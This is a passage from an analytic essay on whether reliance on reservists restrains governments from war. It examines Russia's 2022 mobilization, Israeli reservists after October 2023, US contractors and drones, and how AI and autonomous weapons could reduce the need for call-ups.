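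Contract soldiers, who sign up for several years, had to do nearly all the fighting. The defence ministry wanted 499,200 of them by 2019 but reported only 394,000 that year. It still claimed to have increased its battalion tactical groups, the units it could send abroad at short notice, from 66 in 2016 to 168 in 2021. Leaked and captured documents suggest that the army did this partly by shrinking its infantry battalions from 461 or 539 positions to about 345, and many battalions had only 230 to 280 soldiers.

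The smallest units suffered most. An infantry squad at full strength now had seven soldiers, three of whom operated its armoured vehicle. Many squads had only five or six, which left two or three to get out and fight. Some vehicles arrived in Ukraine with only their crews. Tanks and armoured vehicles need infantry to prevent ambushes and take towns, so the shortage helps explain the heavy early losses. The army also lacked drivers for its supply convoys because it had relied too heavily on conscripts to drive them in peacetime.

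Russia filled some of the gaps with men mobilized in the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, fighters from the private military company Wagner, and riot police, some of whom invaded in unarmoured police trucks.

### Putin's promise about conscripts

Russian law generally prevents the government from using conscripts abroad except in time of war. Putin called the invasion a "special military operation" so that he did not have to tell Russians they were at war, but that label also ruled out using conscripts, who made up about a third of his soldiers. KTVZ's *Russia admits conscripts have been fighting in Ukraine, despite Putin’s previous denials* reports that on 8 March 2022 he promised that conscripts would not fight and that no more reservists would be called up. The next day, the defence ministry admitted that some conscripts were in Ukraine and that Ukrainian forces had captured several,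 according to Malay Mail (2022). A military prosecutor later said that one district had sent about 600 and about 12 officers had faced consequences, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian military prosecutor says ‘about 12 officers’ held accountable for involving conscripts* (2022).

After those first weeks the government mostly kept conscripts out of Ukraine. Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) found no apparent large-scale deployment of conscripts there since then. Conscripts may serve only on Russian territory, but the government found ways to loosen that limit. Russia now claims four Ukrainian regions as its own, though experts interviewed for the Danish Immigration Service and Swedish Migration Agency's *Russia* (2025) disagreed about whether conscripts serve there. The law also allows conscripts to fight terrorists, so when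 Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024, officials classified the incursion as terrorism. Conscripts made up most of the border force and were hit hardest.

A Ukrainian government project has named 217 Russian conscripts who died between February 2022 and April 2025, according to *Conditions of service*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The list comes from one side in the war and may be incomplete, but the number is small for a war this size. The rule seems to have protected most conscripts, but it did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine.

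### The mobilization of September 2022

By September 2022 some Russian units near Kharkiv were at only 25 to 40 percent of full strength, and many contract soldiers were refusing to deploy. Ukraine broke through there, and on 21 September, after waiting seven months, Putin ordered a partial mobilization of 300,000 people. Kofman writes that Russian leaders since the 1990s have been "loath" to mobilize, and cites the wars in Chechnya and the 2014 invasion of Ukraine as earlier examples.

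The delay made the mobilization less useful. Russian soldiers do most of their training in their units, and the officers who would have trained the newcomers were already in Ukraine or dead. The mobilized men stabilized the front and rebuilt the infantry battalions, but they did not restore the army's ability to attack.

Russians noticed the call-up at once. The Levada Center, an independent pollster, surveyed 1,631 adults in the week after the announcement. Euronews (2022) reports that 47 percent felt anxiety, fear or horror and 23 percent felt pride. The share who thought the operation was going to plan had fallen from 73 percent in May to 53 percent, according to RFE/RL. The Moscow Times (2022) reports that Putin's approval fell from 83 percent to 77, its biggest drop since he raised the retirement age in 2018, and that an estimated 200,000 people left the country in a week. By mid-October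 the police had arrested more than 2,400 protesters, according to Snopes' *Scholar* (2022).

The defeat near Kharkiv may explain some of the fall in confidence, and Russians have reason to be careful with pollsters. But the question about feelings was specifically about the mobilization, and people do not leave their country in such numbers over a distant defeat. *Mobilisation in Russia* (2023), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, says the call-up made many Russians realize that their country was fighting a real war. It also found that the drop in public mood was short-lived.

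### Money and prisoners instead of a second call-up

A year later the defence ministry said it planned no further mobilization because enough contract soldiers and volunteers had signed up, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Defence Ministry says new conscripts will not be sent to fight* (2023). The government offered high salaries, and in 2023 it let 18-year-olds sign contracts straight after school. The Moscow Times' *So You've Been Drafted Into the Russian Army* (2025) reports that they can reach the front four weeks after signing. Most cannot leave when their contracts run out. Wagner, which did most of the fighting for Bakhmut, used convicts as expendable assault troops, and the regular military then formed its own convict units.

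Some of these recruits had little choice. EUAA describes commanders who threatened or deceived conscripts into signing contracts, and others who forged their signatures. Once a conscript becomes a contract soldier, he loses his legal protection and commanders can send him to the front immediately.

Like American volunteers, Russians who sign up one by one attract little notice, whereas a mobilization order frightens every household with a man of the right age. The Russian government may also have found contract soldiers easier to train and keep. But its willingness to pay so much, and to recruit from prisons, suggests that it did not want to repeat the mobilization of September 2022.

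### Israeli pilots and the judicial dispute of 2023

Israel has a small standing army made up largely of conscripts, who usually serve two to three years and can then spend decades in the reserves. The Times of Israel's *IDF to draw down reserve deployments by 30% amid soaring fatigue* puts the number of active soldiers at about 100,000, roughly a third of the number of reservists Israel called up in October 2023.

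Israel's air force depends especially on people who keep flying after they finish their required service. Air force veterans told the press that these volunteers made up about half the crews on combat missions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Israeli air force reservists threaten to stop volunteering over judicial overhaul* (2023). When Benjamin Netanyahu's government set out to limit the Supreme Court's powers, many of them threatened to stop volunteering. Common Dreams reports that 1,142 air force reservists, including 235 fighter pilots, signed a letter making that threat on 21 July 2023. Porat (2023), in *Israeli army moves to centre-stage in judicial reform controversy*, counts some 10,000 reservists who made the same threat a day later.

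The evening before the air force letter, Netanyahu said in a televised address that in a democracy the military "does not compel the government". Parliament passed the first of the laws on 24 July.

These reservists threatened to withhold skills that the air force could not replace, which they could do legally because they were volunteers. The Abrams Doctrine describes a different kind of pressure, in which a call-up alarms the public. The dispute was also about a domestic law, so it gives little indication of whether they would have refused to fight a war they opposed. The threat failed, even though the air force needed them badly.

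### After 7 October 2023

After Hamas killed roughly 1,200 people in its attack on southern Israel and took about 250 hostages, so many reservists reported that some units had more people than they had called. About 318,000 people served in the first ten months of the war, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *The Arrangements for the Payment of Compensation for Reserve Service* (2025). That is about 3 percent of Israel's population. The same share of Americans would be around 11 million, about fourteen times the authorized strength of the American reserves.

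The comptroller, the government's official auditor, also measured the effects on reservists and their employers.

| Measure | Before the war | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average service per reservist | 10 to 13 days a year | 110 days in ten months |
| State compensation for reserve service | 5.3 billion shekels in 45 months | 20 billion shekels in ten months |
| Employers' requests to dismiss reservists | 79 in nine months | 542 in eight months |
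| Requests that the defence ministry granted | 41 | 244 |

If 318,000 people served 110 days each over ten months, an average of about 117,000 reservists would have been on duty at any time, more than the whole active army. Yet only 11 percent of non-Arab residents aged 23 to 47 served in that period. Nearly a fifth of reservists were students.

Reserve duty remained long, averaging 94 days in 2024 and 78 in 2025, according to official figures in Fabian's *IDF plans shorter reserve duty, more training for standing forces in 2027*. The army plans a maximum of 58 days for 2027. Ynetnews' *IDF again promises drop in reserve duty days in 2027* notes that officials had repeatedly promised such limits but never fully applied them. New operations kept intervening, including two wars with Iran and a ground offensive in Lebanon in 2026.

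### How many reservists stopped coming

Estimates of Israeli reservist turnout vary widely. The Times of Israel, citing the army, gives 120 percent on 7 October and less than half that by mid-2025. Ynetnews' *Drop in reservists willing to serve raises concern* put average turnout at 75 to 85 percent about a year into the war. Newser's *Israel's Reservist Turnout as Low as 50%* summarizes an August 2025 New York Times report. The Media Line's *Survey Finds Israeli Reservists Skipping Duty Over Home Front Burnout* describes a survey of reserve commanders that suggests a milder problem. Although 85 percent of the commanders had seen turnout fall, the survey put absences at just over 10 percent of reservists.

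The decline in turnout is well established, but its size is uncertain because the press estimates may describe different units and call-ups, and the army's own percentages are open to question. In Ynetnews' *'People simply aren't showing up'*, one critic said that volunteers attached from outside a unit made its turnout look better than it was.

In October 2026 the Israeli army's chief reserve officer, Brigadier General Benny Ben Ari, said that whenever fighting peaked, everyone called up had reported for duty. He also warned that reservists' families and other sources of support were nearing their limit (Ben Kimon, 2026, *‘We’re still short on combat troops’*). Ben Ari has reason to praise the people he depends on, but his claim about turnout is plausible, because reservists could easily skip a routine tour and still report in an emergency.

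The strain affected operations. In mid-2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, reportedly ordered a 30 percent cut in the reservists deployed to combat zones, though the army had not confirmed it. A military source said the army would accept a smaller force in places like Gaza. But that August the army called up 60,000 reservists for an offensive on Gaza City, Keinon reports in *As IDF calls up 60,000 reservists, Israel wrestles with motivation, service, sacrifice*.

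The army also sought more reservists by bringing back tens of thousands of people it had released and raising the exemption age for some jobs. A senior personnel officer told parliament in November 2026 that the reserve had grown by about 35 percent since 2023, according to i24NEWS's *Head of the IDF Manpower Directorate’s staff warns* (2026).

Much of the anger was about people who were not serving. Some 80,000 ultra-Orthodox men aged 18 to 24 are believed to be eligible but have not enlisted, while the army says it needs 12,000 recruits. Some reservists also doubted the war or distrusted the government. But people can demand that others serve too without wanting the war to end, and meeting that demand would give the government more soldiers.

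### What the two wars imply for the United States

Putin's army needed reservists, but he invaded Ukraine without calling them up, with a force too small for the task. He expected Ukraine to surrender quickly, and Kofman and Lee think parts of the military had overstated how ready they were. Dependence on a call-up can restrain a leader only if he believes he needs the people he would call up.

Israel's June 2025 war with Iran is a better test of whether relying on reservists prevents wars than its response in October 2023, which cannot test this because Hamas had already attacked. In 2025 the government chose when to begin the war, and it called up more reservists even though they were already exhausted. But the war was short and fought mainly from the air, so it needed far fewer soldiers than the war in Gaza.

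Neither country stopped fighting because it ran short of reservists. Russia's shortage might have forced Putin to retreat or negotiate if he had kept refusing to mobilize, but he ordered a mobilization after seven months. In Israel, reservists' exhaustion limited the number of troops available more than it limited the length of the war. Israel's 2027 plan should reduce the burden on reservists, but Fleming (2026) reports in *IDF caps 2027 reserve duty at 58 days* that the forces in the field will still be three times their pre-war size.

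The Russian call-up is the strongest evidence that mobilization makes a war more public. It alarmed people who had been able to ignore the fighting for half a year. In Israel, the attack itself had alarmed the public before the call-up.

Russians alarmed by the mobilization had few ways to put pressure on the government. The police broke up protests, and *Armies and Autocrats*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that Putin's sole control of the armed forces had driven honest debate out of military affairs. An American president would face a free press, elections and a Congress that can refuse funding. But the Russian mobilization compelled people who had not volunteered for the reserves, so it was closer to an American draft than to a Guard call-up. American surveys have found opposition to a draft but not to Guard call-ups.

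Israelis tolerated long and repeated service because the fighting was close to home and they thought their country was in danger. Few Americans have felt this way about the distant wars for which their government has called up reservists since 1990. Israel's experience therefore probably overstates how long American reservists would keep reporting without serious protest.

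## Contractors, drones and AI as substitutes for citizen soldiers

Putin avoided a second mobilization by paying people to fight. American presidents have more often paid civilians to do support work that reservists would otherwise have done, and used aircraft and drones for some of the fighting. Contractors weaken the restraint on going to war by reducing the need for a call-up, while drones weaken it by reducing the casualties that voters notice. AI could eventually weaken it in both ways.

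### Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States had about five troops for every contractor in Vietnam and 2.5 in Korea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Record number of US contractors in Iraq*. In Iraq it had roughly one, a ratio similar to that of the much smaller Balkan operations in the 1990s. In *Contractors’ Support of U.S. Operations in Iraq*, Frisk and Trunkey (2008) estimated for the Congressional Budget Office that at least 190,000 contractors were working in Iraq and nearby countries in early 2008.

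*Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Peters, 2021) gives the numbers for each quarter. The table shows four of them.

| Place and time | U.S. troops | Pentagon contractors | Contractors per 100 troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, late 2007 | 161,783 | 163,591 | 101 |
| Afghanistan, early 2011 | 99,800 | 90,339 | 91 |
| Afghanistan, early 2012 | 88,200 | 117,227 | 133 |
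| Afghanistan, early 2017 | 8,400 | 24,900 | 296 |

The last ratio is too high because the Pentagon left out troops on short assignments. When it began counting them in August 2017, its troop count for Afghanistan rose from 8,300 to 11,100, which lowers the ratio to about 213 contractors for every 100 troops.

Many of these contractors did the same work as reserve support units. Under the Army's largest contract, the Logistics Civil Augmentation Program, they ran dining halls, distributed fuel, maintained equipment, and stored and supplied ammunition. The Army spent more than $22 billion on it in the region from 2003 through 2007. The Army had been unable to find civilians to handle its ammunition in Saudi Arabia in 1990, but it signed this contract in December 2001, fifteen months before the invasion of Iraq. Private security firms guarded bases and convoys, a job military police might otherwise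 have done, and had more than 28,000 employees in Afghanistan in mid-2012.

Hiring a contractor requires no call-up order, so nobody has to determine that the active forces need reinforcement or report a mobilization to Congress. It also disrupts fewer American communities. Only about 20 percent of the 190,000 contractors around Iraq, or roughly 38,000 people, were U.S. citizens, and they had applied for their jobs individually. Most of the others had no representative in Congress.

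If reservists had done 50,000 of these jobs, each serving one year in six as Rumsfeld wanted, the Army would have needed a pool of 300,000 people with the right skills. The whole Army Reserve now has an authorized strength of 172,000. So contractors probably spared the government a much larger call-up, or reservists even more frequent tours. But they did not replace reservists altogether, since Bush still mobilized more than 100,000 a year.

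Like reservists, contractors cost the government little in peacetime. Frisk and Trunkey found that a private security contract cost about as much as a comparable military unit, but that the government could let the contract lapse after the war. The main military drawback is that a commander cannot simply order a contractor to do something else, because the contractor's duties depend on the contract, which a government contracting officer manages.

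The military can also use contractors to get around a limit on the number of soldiers. Barack Obama capped troop numbers in Afghanistan, and in February 2017 General John Nicholson, the American commander there, told senators that the military had to "substitute contractors for soldiers" to stay under the cap. Peters is more cautious, because the ratio of contractors to troops would have risen anyway as troops went home. The House tried to discourage the practice in that year's defence bill, but the final version only required the Pentagon to brief Congress on how it would avoid such substitution.

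### The people behind a drone patrol

Air power lets a president fight without sending many soldiers, but not always without calling up reservists. Bill Clinton called them up for Kosovo even though the United States and its allies fought that war from the air. Drones also remove the pilot from danger, but they still need a lot of people.

A combat air patrol keeps one aircraft in the air around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives an older estimate that one patrol by Predator or Reaper drones needed about 170 people. A patrol by the larger Global Hawk needed about 260, some 160 of whom analysed its images.

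Very few of the 170 fly the aircraft. A Predator or Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls its cameras. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and filling both takes between eight and nine. Leave and training would raise that number, but even doubling it would account for only about a tenth of the 170. The U.S. Air Force says the patrols draw on more than 30 career fields, including maintenance, intelligence and weather forecasting. Some of these people have to work near the fighting because the drones need crews on the ground for takeoff and landing, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* points out.

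The Air Force has struggled to find enough drone crews. It had 1,320 drone pilots in September 2019 but was authorized to have 1,652, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). The gap was about as large as in 2015 because the Air Force had added positions as fast as it filled them. GAO found that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots had grown by 76 percent since fiscal 2013, while its requirement for fighter pilots had stayed about the same. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, GAO recommended that the Air Force measure whether it was recruiting and keeping enough crews to give them regular breaks from combat duty.

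Still, 170 people per patrol is few by the Army's standards. The Air Force once reported flying 60 Predator and Reaper patrols a day, which at that rate would take about 10,200 people, fewer than the 12,050 or so in a single infantry brigade with its support. Most drone personnel can also work far from the war, so their families and neighbours have much less reason to worry about them.

### Whether drones make force more popular

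People who worry that drones make war too easy usually assume that the public will support a strike more readily if no American can die in it. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested this with a series of survey experiments in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* and concluded that drones have had important but "nuanced" effects on Americans' support for using force. In an early experiment published in The American Prospect, replacing soldiers with drones noticeably increased people's willingness to use force. The possibility of civilian casualties reduced support the most, which surprised the researcher. However, the people surveyed were not a random sample of Americans.

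By changing the weapon, these experiments may also have changed what participants believed about the mission. People who read that the government is sending drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for troops, while those who read about ground troops may infer that it is safer. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, tried to remove this problem by telling people that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. In three experiments, support did not differ between the two.

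The result is more persuasive because Walsh had co-written the book whose design he was retesting. It suggests that using drones does not in itself make an attack more popular. Other survey research suggests the same. CNAS (2016), a Washington think tank, warned that polls about drone strikes might be measuring opinions about air strikes of any kind. According to Political Violence at a Glance, in many situations Americans either knew little about the difference between manned and unmanned aircraft or had no clear preference.

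But a president who uses drones may avoid losing support later in a war, even if he gains none at the start. McDonald and Walsh asked about an attack before anyone had died in it. Over a long war, ground troops suffer far more casualties than drone crews, and George W. Bush lost votes in 2004 in the states with the most casualties.

### AI in sensing, targeting and piloting

AI has made the most progress in finding targets and attacking them. During Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, software from the American company Palantir tracked Russian positions in real time and used machine vision to help target Russian units, according to *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026). This kind of software could reduce the number of image analysts, one of the largest groups behind a drone patrol. If half as many analysts could study a Global Hawk's images, the patrol would need 180 people instead of 260. But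 the Air Force could instead keep the same analysts and fly more patrols.

Some targeting has been automatic for decades. The Patriot air-defence missile has a mode in which it classifies, tracks and attacks incoming aircraft and missiles without waiting for a person, because people react too slowly. Attack weapons with this much autonomy are newer. Severini writes that both sides in Ukraine have used fully autonomous drones and that these have killed people, but that full autonomy has only begun to affect strategy.

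Machines with nobody on board can still need soldiers to operate them. In December 2024 Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones. The machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. No Ukrainian soldiers were on the battlefield, but soldiers steered the machines from elsewhere. Most such systems need a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam. Both armies therefore also control drones through thin fibre-optic cables, which limit the drones' range.

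Drones have not solved Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. *Ghost in the Machine*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites a British research institute's estimate that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month in 2023. President Volodymyr Zelensky then set out to produce a million in 2024. Severini nonetheless describes severe manpower shortages, draft-dodging and desertion. The shortage is a reason to use drones, since even an inferior robot is worth buying if it saves a soldier the army cannot replace. Russia also claimed to be training thousands of drone operators while it struggled to find enough soldiers.

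Drone forces would need far fewer operators if one person could supervise many drones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a 2026 RAND analysis in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 advanced autonomous jets, although the jets can destroy nine enemy aircraft for each jet lost. This fits Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War that calculates a force's strength as its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500.

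If numbers matter that much, an air force will want more aircraft than it can find pilots for. The cheaper force needs 950 operators at a time if each controls one drone, but would need 19 if each could supervise 50. The government could then enlarge its force by ordering more drones, without recruiting or calling up anyone to fly them.

### AI in supply, repair, planning and command

AI seems to have had the least effect on the support jobs that the Army leaves mostly to reservists. Severini expects machines to gradually take over the fighting "tooth" of an army, while people move into a "tail" that maintains and improves the machines and trains others to use them. If this forecast is right, AI will replace infantry and pilots, who are mostly regulars, before it replaces the truck drivers and engineers in the reserves.

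More machines may even increase the work of supplying an army. *Ghost in the Machine* argues that using them in greater numbers strains factories and military supply plans. Drones need no food, but someone has to ship them to the war, along with their batteries and ammunition. Mechanics have to keep a large drone such as the Reaper flying for years, but an army can replace a small one that breaks. Cheap drones therefore move some of the work from mechanics near the front to factory workers, whom the president does not have to call up.

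The American military already uses AI for wartime planning. Project Maven, a Pentagon software programme, began with a $70 million contract and is now worth $1.5 billion. Palantir now does much of the work, and the AI company Anthropic contributed to the software for use in the war with Iran. Severini reports that the military also used Anthropic's AI model Claude during its strikes there. He does not say how many planners the software replaced, and it may instead have helped the same staff choose more targets in the same time.

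Severini thinks that as governments need fewer soldiers, they will depend more on the companies that make their machines. Google left Maven in 2018 after its employees staged a protest a little like the Israeli pilots' threat to stop volunteering. But Palantir took over the work and the programme continued. In 2026 the military kept using Claude during a dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. Companies and their engineers may have some power to refuse, but they do not represent the public, and the government can sometimes replace them.

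People still make the command decisions. Soldiers directed the attack at Lyptsi, and even a Patriot battery in automatic mode carries out a task set by officers. Severini claims that automated command centres can process more information than any human operator, which is a reason to give them more of the work. *Ghost in the Machine* quotes the analyst Paul Scharre, who warns that widespread military AI could reduce human control and make escalation harder to manage. Automating command decisions would do little to reduce call-ups, however, because very few people make them.

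AI is therefore more likely to make a call-up unnecessary by changing how a government fights than by replacing reservists. An infantry brigade abroad will probably need reserve truck companies for years to come, but a president who sends drones and missiles instead needs far fewer trucks.

### How autonomous weapons might make war likelier

Major Bradley Craycraft, a U.S. Army strategist, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026) that autonomous weapons will remove the public from war. He writes that kings who needed large armies of musketeers had to give ordinary people rights and a share in politics in return. A government that fights with machines doesn't need those soldiers, so it can wage war without the public debate and grief that used to slow it down. He concedes that the volunteer army and long-range strikes had already begun this separation. His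 history explains why a government might once have needed its people's consent, but he offers no evidence on how much their reluctance has prevented wars.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model to examine the decision to fight. Two major powers confront each other over a third country, and each side's best choice depends on what the other will do. In this model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, reducing the economic cost of the war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting.

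A much simpler calculation with invented numbers illustrates the three effects. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a government. It attacks if 100 times its chance of winning, plus the political benefit of fighting, exceeds the cost.

| Situation | Chance of winning | Political benefit | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without autonomous weapons | 40% | 5 | 50 | −5 |
| Better chance of winning | 50% | 5 | 50 | +5 |
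| Cheaper war | 40% | 5 | 40 | +5 |
| Greater political benefit | 40% | 15 | 50 | +5 |

Any one of the changes is enough to make the government start a war it would otherwise avoid, but this government was already close to attacking. If it had expected to lose 40, even all three changes together would not have led it to attack. The dissertation likewise describes the effects as marginal and not guaranteed.

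This caution is justified because the attacker's chance of winning may return to 40 percent, or fall below it, if the defender buys the same weapons. Machines also do not always make war cheaper. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX haggled over the subscription for controlling unmanned munitions, and Severini reports that the price of each drone doubled. *Ghost in the Machine* notes that the basic American defence budget grew from about $480 billion in 2008 to a request for $895 billion in 2024, while the active forces shrank from 1.5 million people to 1.28 million. Inflation accounts for part of the budget increase.

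The dissertation also tested public opinion in Russia, where robotic weapons had no significant effect on support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the largest effect. This resembles McDonald and Walsh's American result, though neither study measured how people react after months of fighting.

RAND recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and lower its costs of mobilization, so that rivals will believe it would defend a third country. This is almost the reverse of the Abrams Doctrine, but both arguments can be right. If a president can send forces to a threatened ally without disrupting civilian life, an enemy may decide not to attack, but the president can also start an unwise war more easily.

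### Why holding territory still takes soldiers

Military leaders have predicted for years that robots would replace some of their troops. In 2014 General Robert Cone, who ran the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, suggested robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. General Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, said in 2020 that a quarter of British troops could be robots within a decade. *Ghost in the Machine* cites these forecasts as examples of a Western belief that machines can make up for smaller armies. The British Army has shrunk by about 30 percent since 2000.

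The article argues that this belief will prove wrong in a war for national survival between opponents with similar technology. Each side can destroy or jam the other's machines, and neither will accept defeat just because it has run out of machines. Both will escalate, and in the end only large numbers of people can decide the war. The article also predicts that using more machines and fewer soldiers will make wars easier to start but harder to finish.

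Its historical example is the 1950s, when Dwight Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet forces. General Matthew Ridgway warned that the "cheap and easy way" of relying on air and naval power could leave a situation on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers could control. Nuclear weapons did not prevent small wars or help much in fighting them, and John F. Kennedy wanted more flexible forces. Putin made a similar mistake in 2022, when he invaded Ukraine with about 150,000 troops. The Soviet Union had sent four times as many into Czechoslovakia, a much smaller country, in 1968.

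At Lyptsi, machines took a position and began to defend it, which partly answers this argument. But a robot that can hold a trench with a machine gun can't necessarily run a town, where someone has to question residents, settle disputes and keep the water running. Some of that work falls to civil affairs soldiers, most of whom are reservists, so an occupation would still require calling up reservists even if robots did all the fighting before it.

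This would not necessarily restrain a president. If he can start a war with machines and discovers only later that he needs soldiers, he will call them up after committing his forces, as George H. W. Bush did in 1990 and Putin did in 2022. Machines could make this sequence more common, so that the public learns how large a war will be only after it has begun.

A government may also want only to destroy a weapons factory, kill an enemy leader or punish an attack, without holding territory. Missiles and drones may be enough for that. The argument that machines cannot replace soldiers is strong for conquest and occupation but much weaker for strikes and raids.

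### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

American forces raided Venezuela in January 2026, and by March the United States was at war with Iran. The raid is a poor test of whether the military depends on reservists, because a president planning such a brief operation can choose forces that are ready. Most reserve units mobilize too slowly for a raid, so any reservists who took part were probably already on duty or able to report almost immediately.

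The war with Iran is a better test, but the evidence is thin. The commander of the Marine Corps Reserve had called nobody up when he wrote to his troops that March, but his letter covers only one service, which depends on its reserves much less than the Army does. The Army and Air Force could have called up air-defence units or aircrews in small groups, which might have drawn less notice than his letter did. Knowing whether the United States fought Iran without a large call-up would require a count of the reservists ordered to duty, by service and type of unit.

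## Force designs that would keep people necessary in AI-heavy forces

The Army came to depend on reservists largely because regulars were scarce and expensive. A force built around drones and AI needs fewer regulars and reservists, so a legislature that wanted it to depend on citizens would have to create that dependence deliberately.

Hardly anyone has proposed a force design that would keep people necessary. Craycraft warns in Small Wars Journal that autonomous weapons will remove the public from war. He ends by asking the West to "re-anchor public accountability" but offers no design for doing so. There seems to be no published plan to put a drone force's mechanics in the reserves so that a president would have to call them up. Any such rule would extend the Army's case by analogy.

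Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published some related rules. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several parties to authorize its use, and geofencing weapons so that they don't work in certain areas. These rules are meant to make it harder for a government to use autonomous weapons against its domestic opponents. They could also be used in a design for foreign wars, though Forethought does not propose this.

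### Five tests from the history of call-ups

The ways governments have avoided call-ups, or gone ahead despite them, suggest five tests for any design.

1. Essential at the start: the operation cannot begin without these people. In 1990 George H. W. Bush sent regulars to Saudi Arabia two weeks before he called up reservists.
2. Hard to replace in a crisis: nobody else can take over their work within weeks. Lyndon Johnson used draftees instead of reservists, and the Army sent active brigades to the Gulf in place of Guard ones.
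3. Costly to remove: the government cannot cheaply redesign the force in peacetime so that it no longer needs them. Full-time support for 30 active brigades would cost about $20 billion a year.
4. Many citizens: enough people have to leave home for the country to notice. A port battalion of 400 can be essential to a division without attracting much attention.
5. Able to refuse: the people can withhold their work. Israel's volunteer pilots could legally do so in 2023, but the American reservists who sued to avoid Vietnam in 1968 lost.

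The Army's own arrangement does well on cost and fairly well on numbers, at least in a large war. It does badly on refusal because American reservists must obey a lawful call-up. This matters a great deal to someone who fears a coup, though it may not if the only aim is to make war public.

The table applies the tests to four possible designs.

| Design | Essential at the start | Hard to replace | Costly to remove | Many citizens | Able to refuse |
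|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve units maintain, arm and supply the machines | Arming and supply, yes; maintenance, often not | Yes, if few regulars or contractors have the skills | Yes, until machines can do the work | Possibly thousands, fewer with automation | Not legally, once called up |
| Minimum crew for each system or group of systems | Yes, while the rule holds | No, unless the law reserves places for reservists | No, once the machines can operate alone | Depends on the ratio | Yes, but each refusal stops only a few machines |
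| Several people or sites must authorize use | Yes | Only if the law says who they are | No, if the lock is only software | No | Yes, and a few refusals can stop everything |
| Cap on systems that can run without these people | Yes, above the cap | As hard as replacing the people it protects | Depends on whether the limit is physical | Only through the other designs | Only through the other designs |

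### Reserve mechanics for 10,000 drones

Suppose a military has 10,000 drones and needs one maintainer for every 20, or 500 in all. If only 150 of them are regulars, it must call up 350 reservists to reach full strength. These figures are invented, but the Pentagon's Replicator initiative, announced in 2023, aimed for tens of thousands of drones, according to *Ghost in the Machine*.

The regulars can keep 3,000 drones flying without a call-up. That may be enough for a small war, but a president who wants to use the whole force for long has to call up the reservists. If engineers then automate most of the repair work, one maintainer can look after 200 drones.

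| Situation | Drones | Drones per maintainer | Maintainers needed | Drones that 150 regulars can maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Some automation | 10,000 | about 67 | 150 | 10,000 |
| More automation | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 10,000, with 100 regulars to spare |
| More automation and a larger fleet | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 30,000 |

At one maintainer per 200 drones, the force needs only 50 people and already has 150 regulars, so the president no longer needs any reservists. The dependence on reservists ends much earlier, at about 67 drones per maintainer, and it can end without anyone deciding to abolish it, because the engineers may only have wanted more reliable drones.

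The last row shows why keeping a fixed share of the maintainers in the reserves is not enough. The larger fleet again needs 500 maintainers, 70 percent of them reservists. But the regulars can now maintain 30,000 drones without a call-up, three times the whole original fleet.

Maintenance also restrains the start of a war less than one would expect from the numbers. A drone that is already in working order can fly immediately, and a cheap one that flies into its target never needs a mechanic. Arming looks like a better job to give to reservists, because a drone without its explosive is not much use as a weapon, but if the only problem is a shortage of people, a government can solve it by starting earlier. If two people need half an hour to arm a drone, 10,000 drones take 10,000 person-hours. The full force of 500 could finish in two ten-hour shifts, and the 150 regulars alone in about seven.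 A president who can prepare quietly for a week therefore does not need the reservists.

Reservists would be essential at the start only if the law gave them a task that regulars cannot do, such as handling a particular explosive, and kept regulars and contractors from learning it. The military would dislike this, with some reason, because an accident or an epidemic in one reserve unit could disable much of the force. Dividing the task among several units in different states would reduce that danger and spread the call-up over more towns, though 350 people is still fewer than the port battalion has.

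Supply work probably offers more scope for keeping people necessary, because machines are likely to take it over later than flying and targeting. A rule that relies on truck drivers and port crews would probably last longer than one that relies on repair. But it would have little effect on a strike launched from home territory.

### Minimum crews

A legislature could instead require a minimum number of people to operate the drones. Forethought's suggested limit on how much force one person can command would have this effect. If nobody could command more than 50 drones, a force of 10,000 would need 200 people on duty at a time. Staffing those 200 seats around the clock would take about 840 people, at the 4.2 people per seat of a drone patrol.

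These people would be essential from the first hour, and each could refuse to launch the 50 drones under her control. One refusal would not stop the operation, but a commander planning something illegal would need 200 people willing to take part.

A minimum crew requirement is a much weaker way to involve the public in a foreign war, because the government could fill every seat with regulars and never call anyone up. The law would have to reserve some places for reservists and define a crew member's job. Without that definition, the military could meet the requirement with people who watch screens while the drones choose their own routes and targets.

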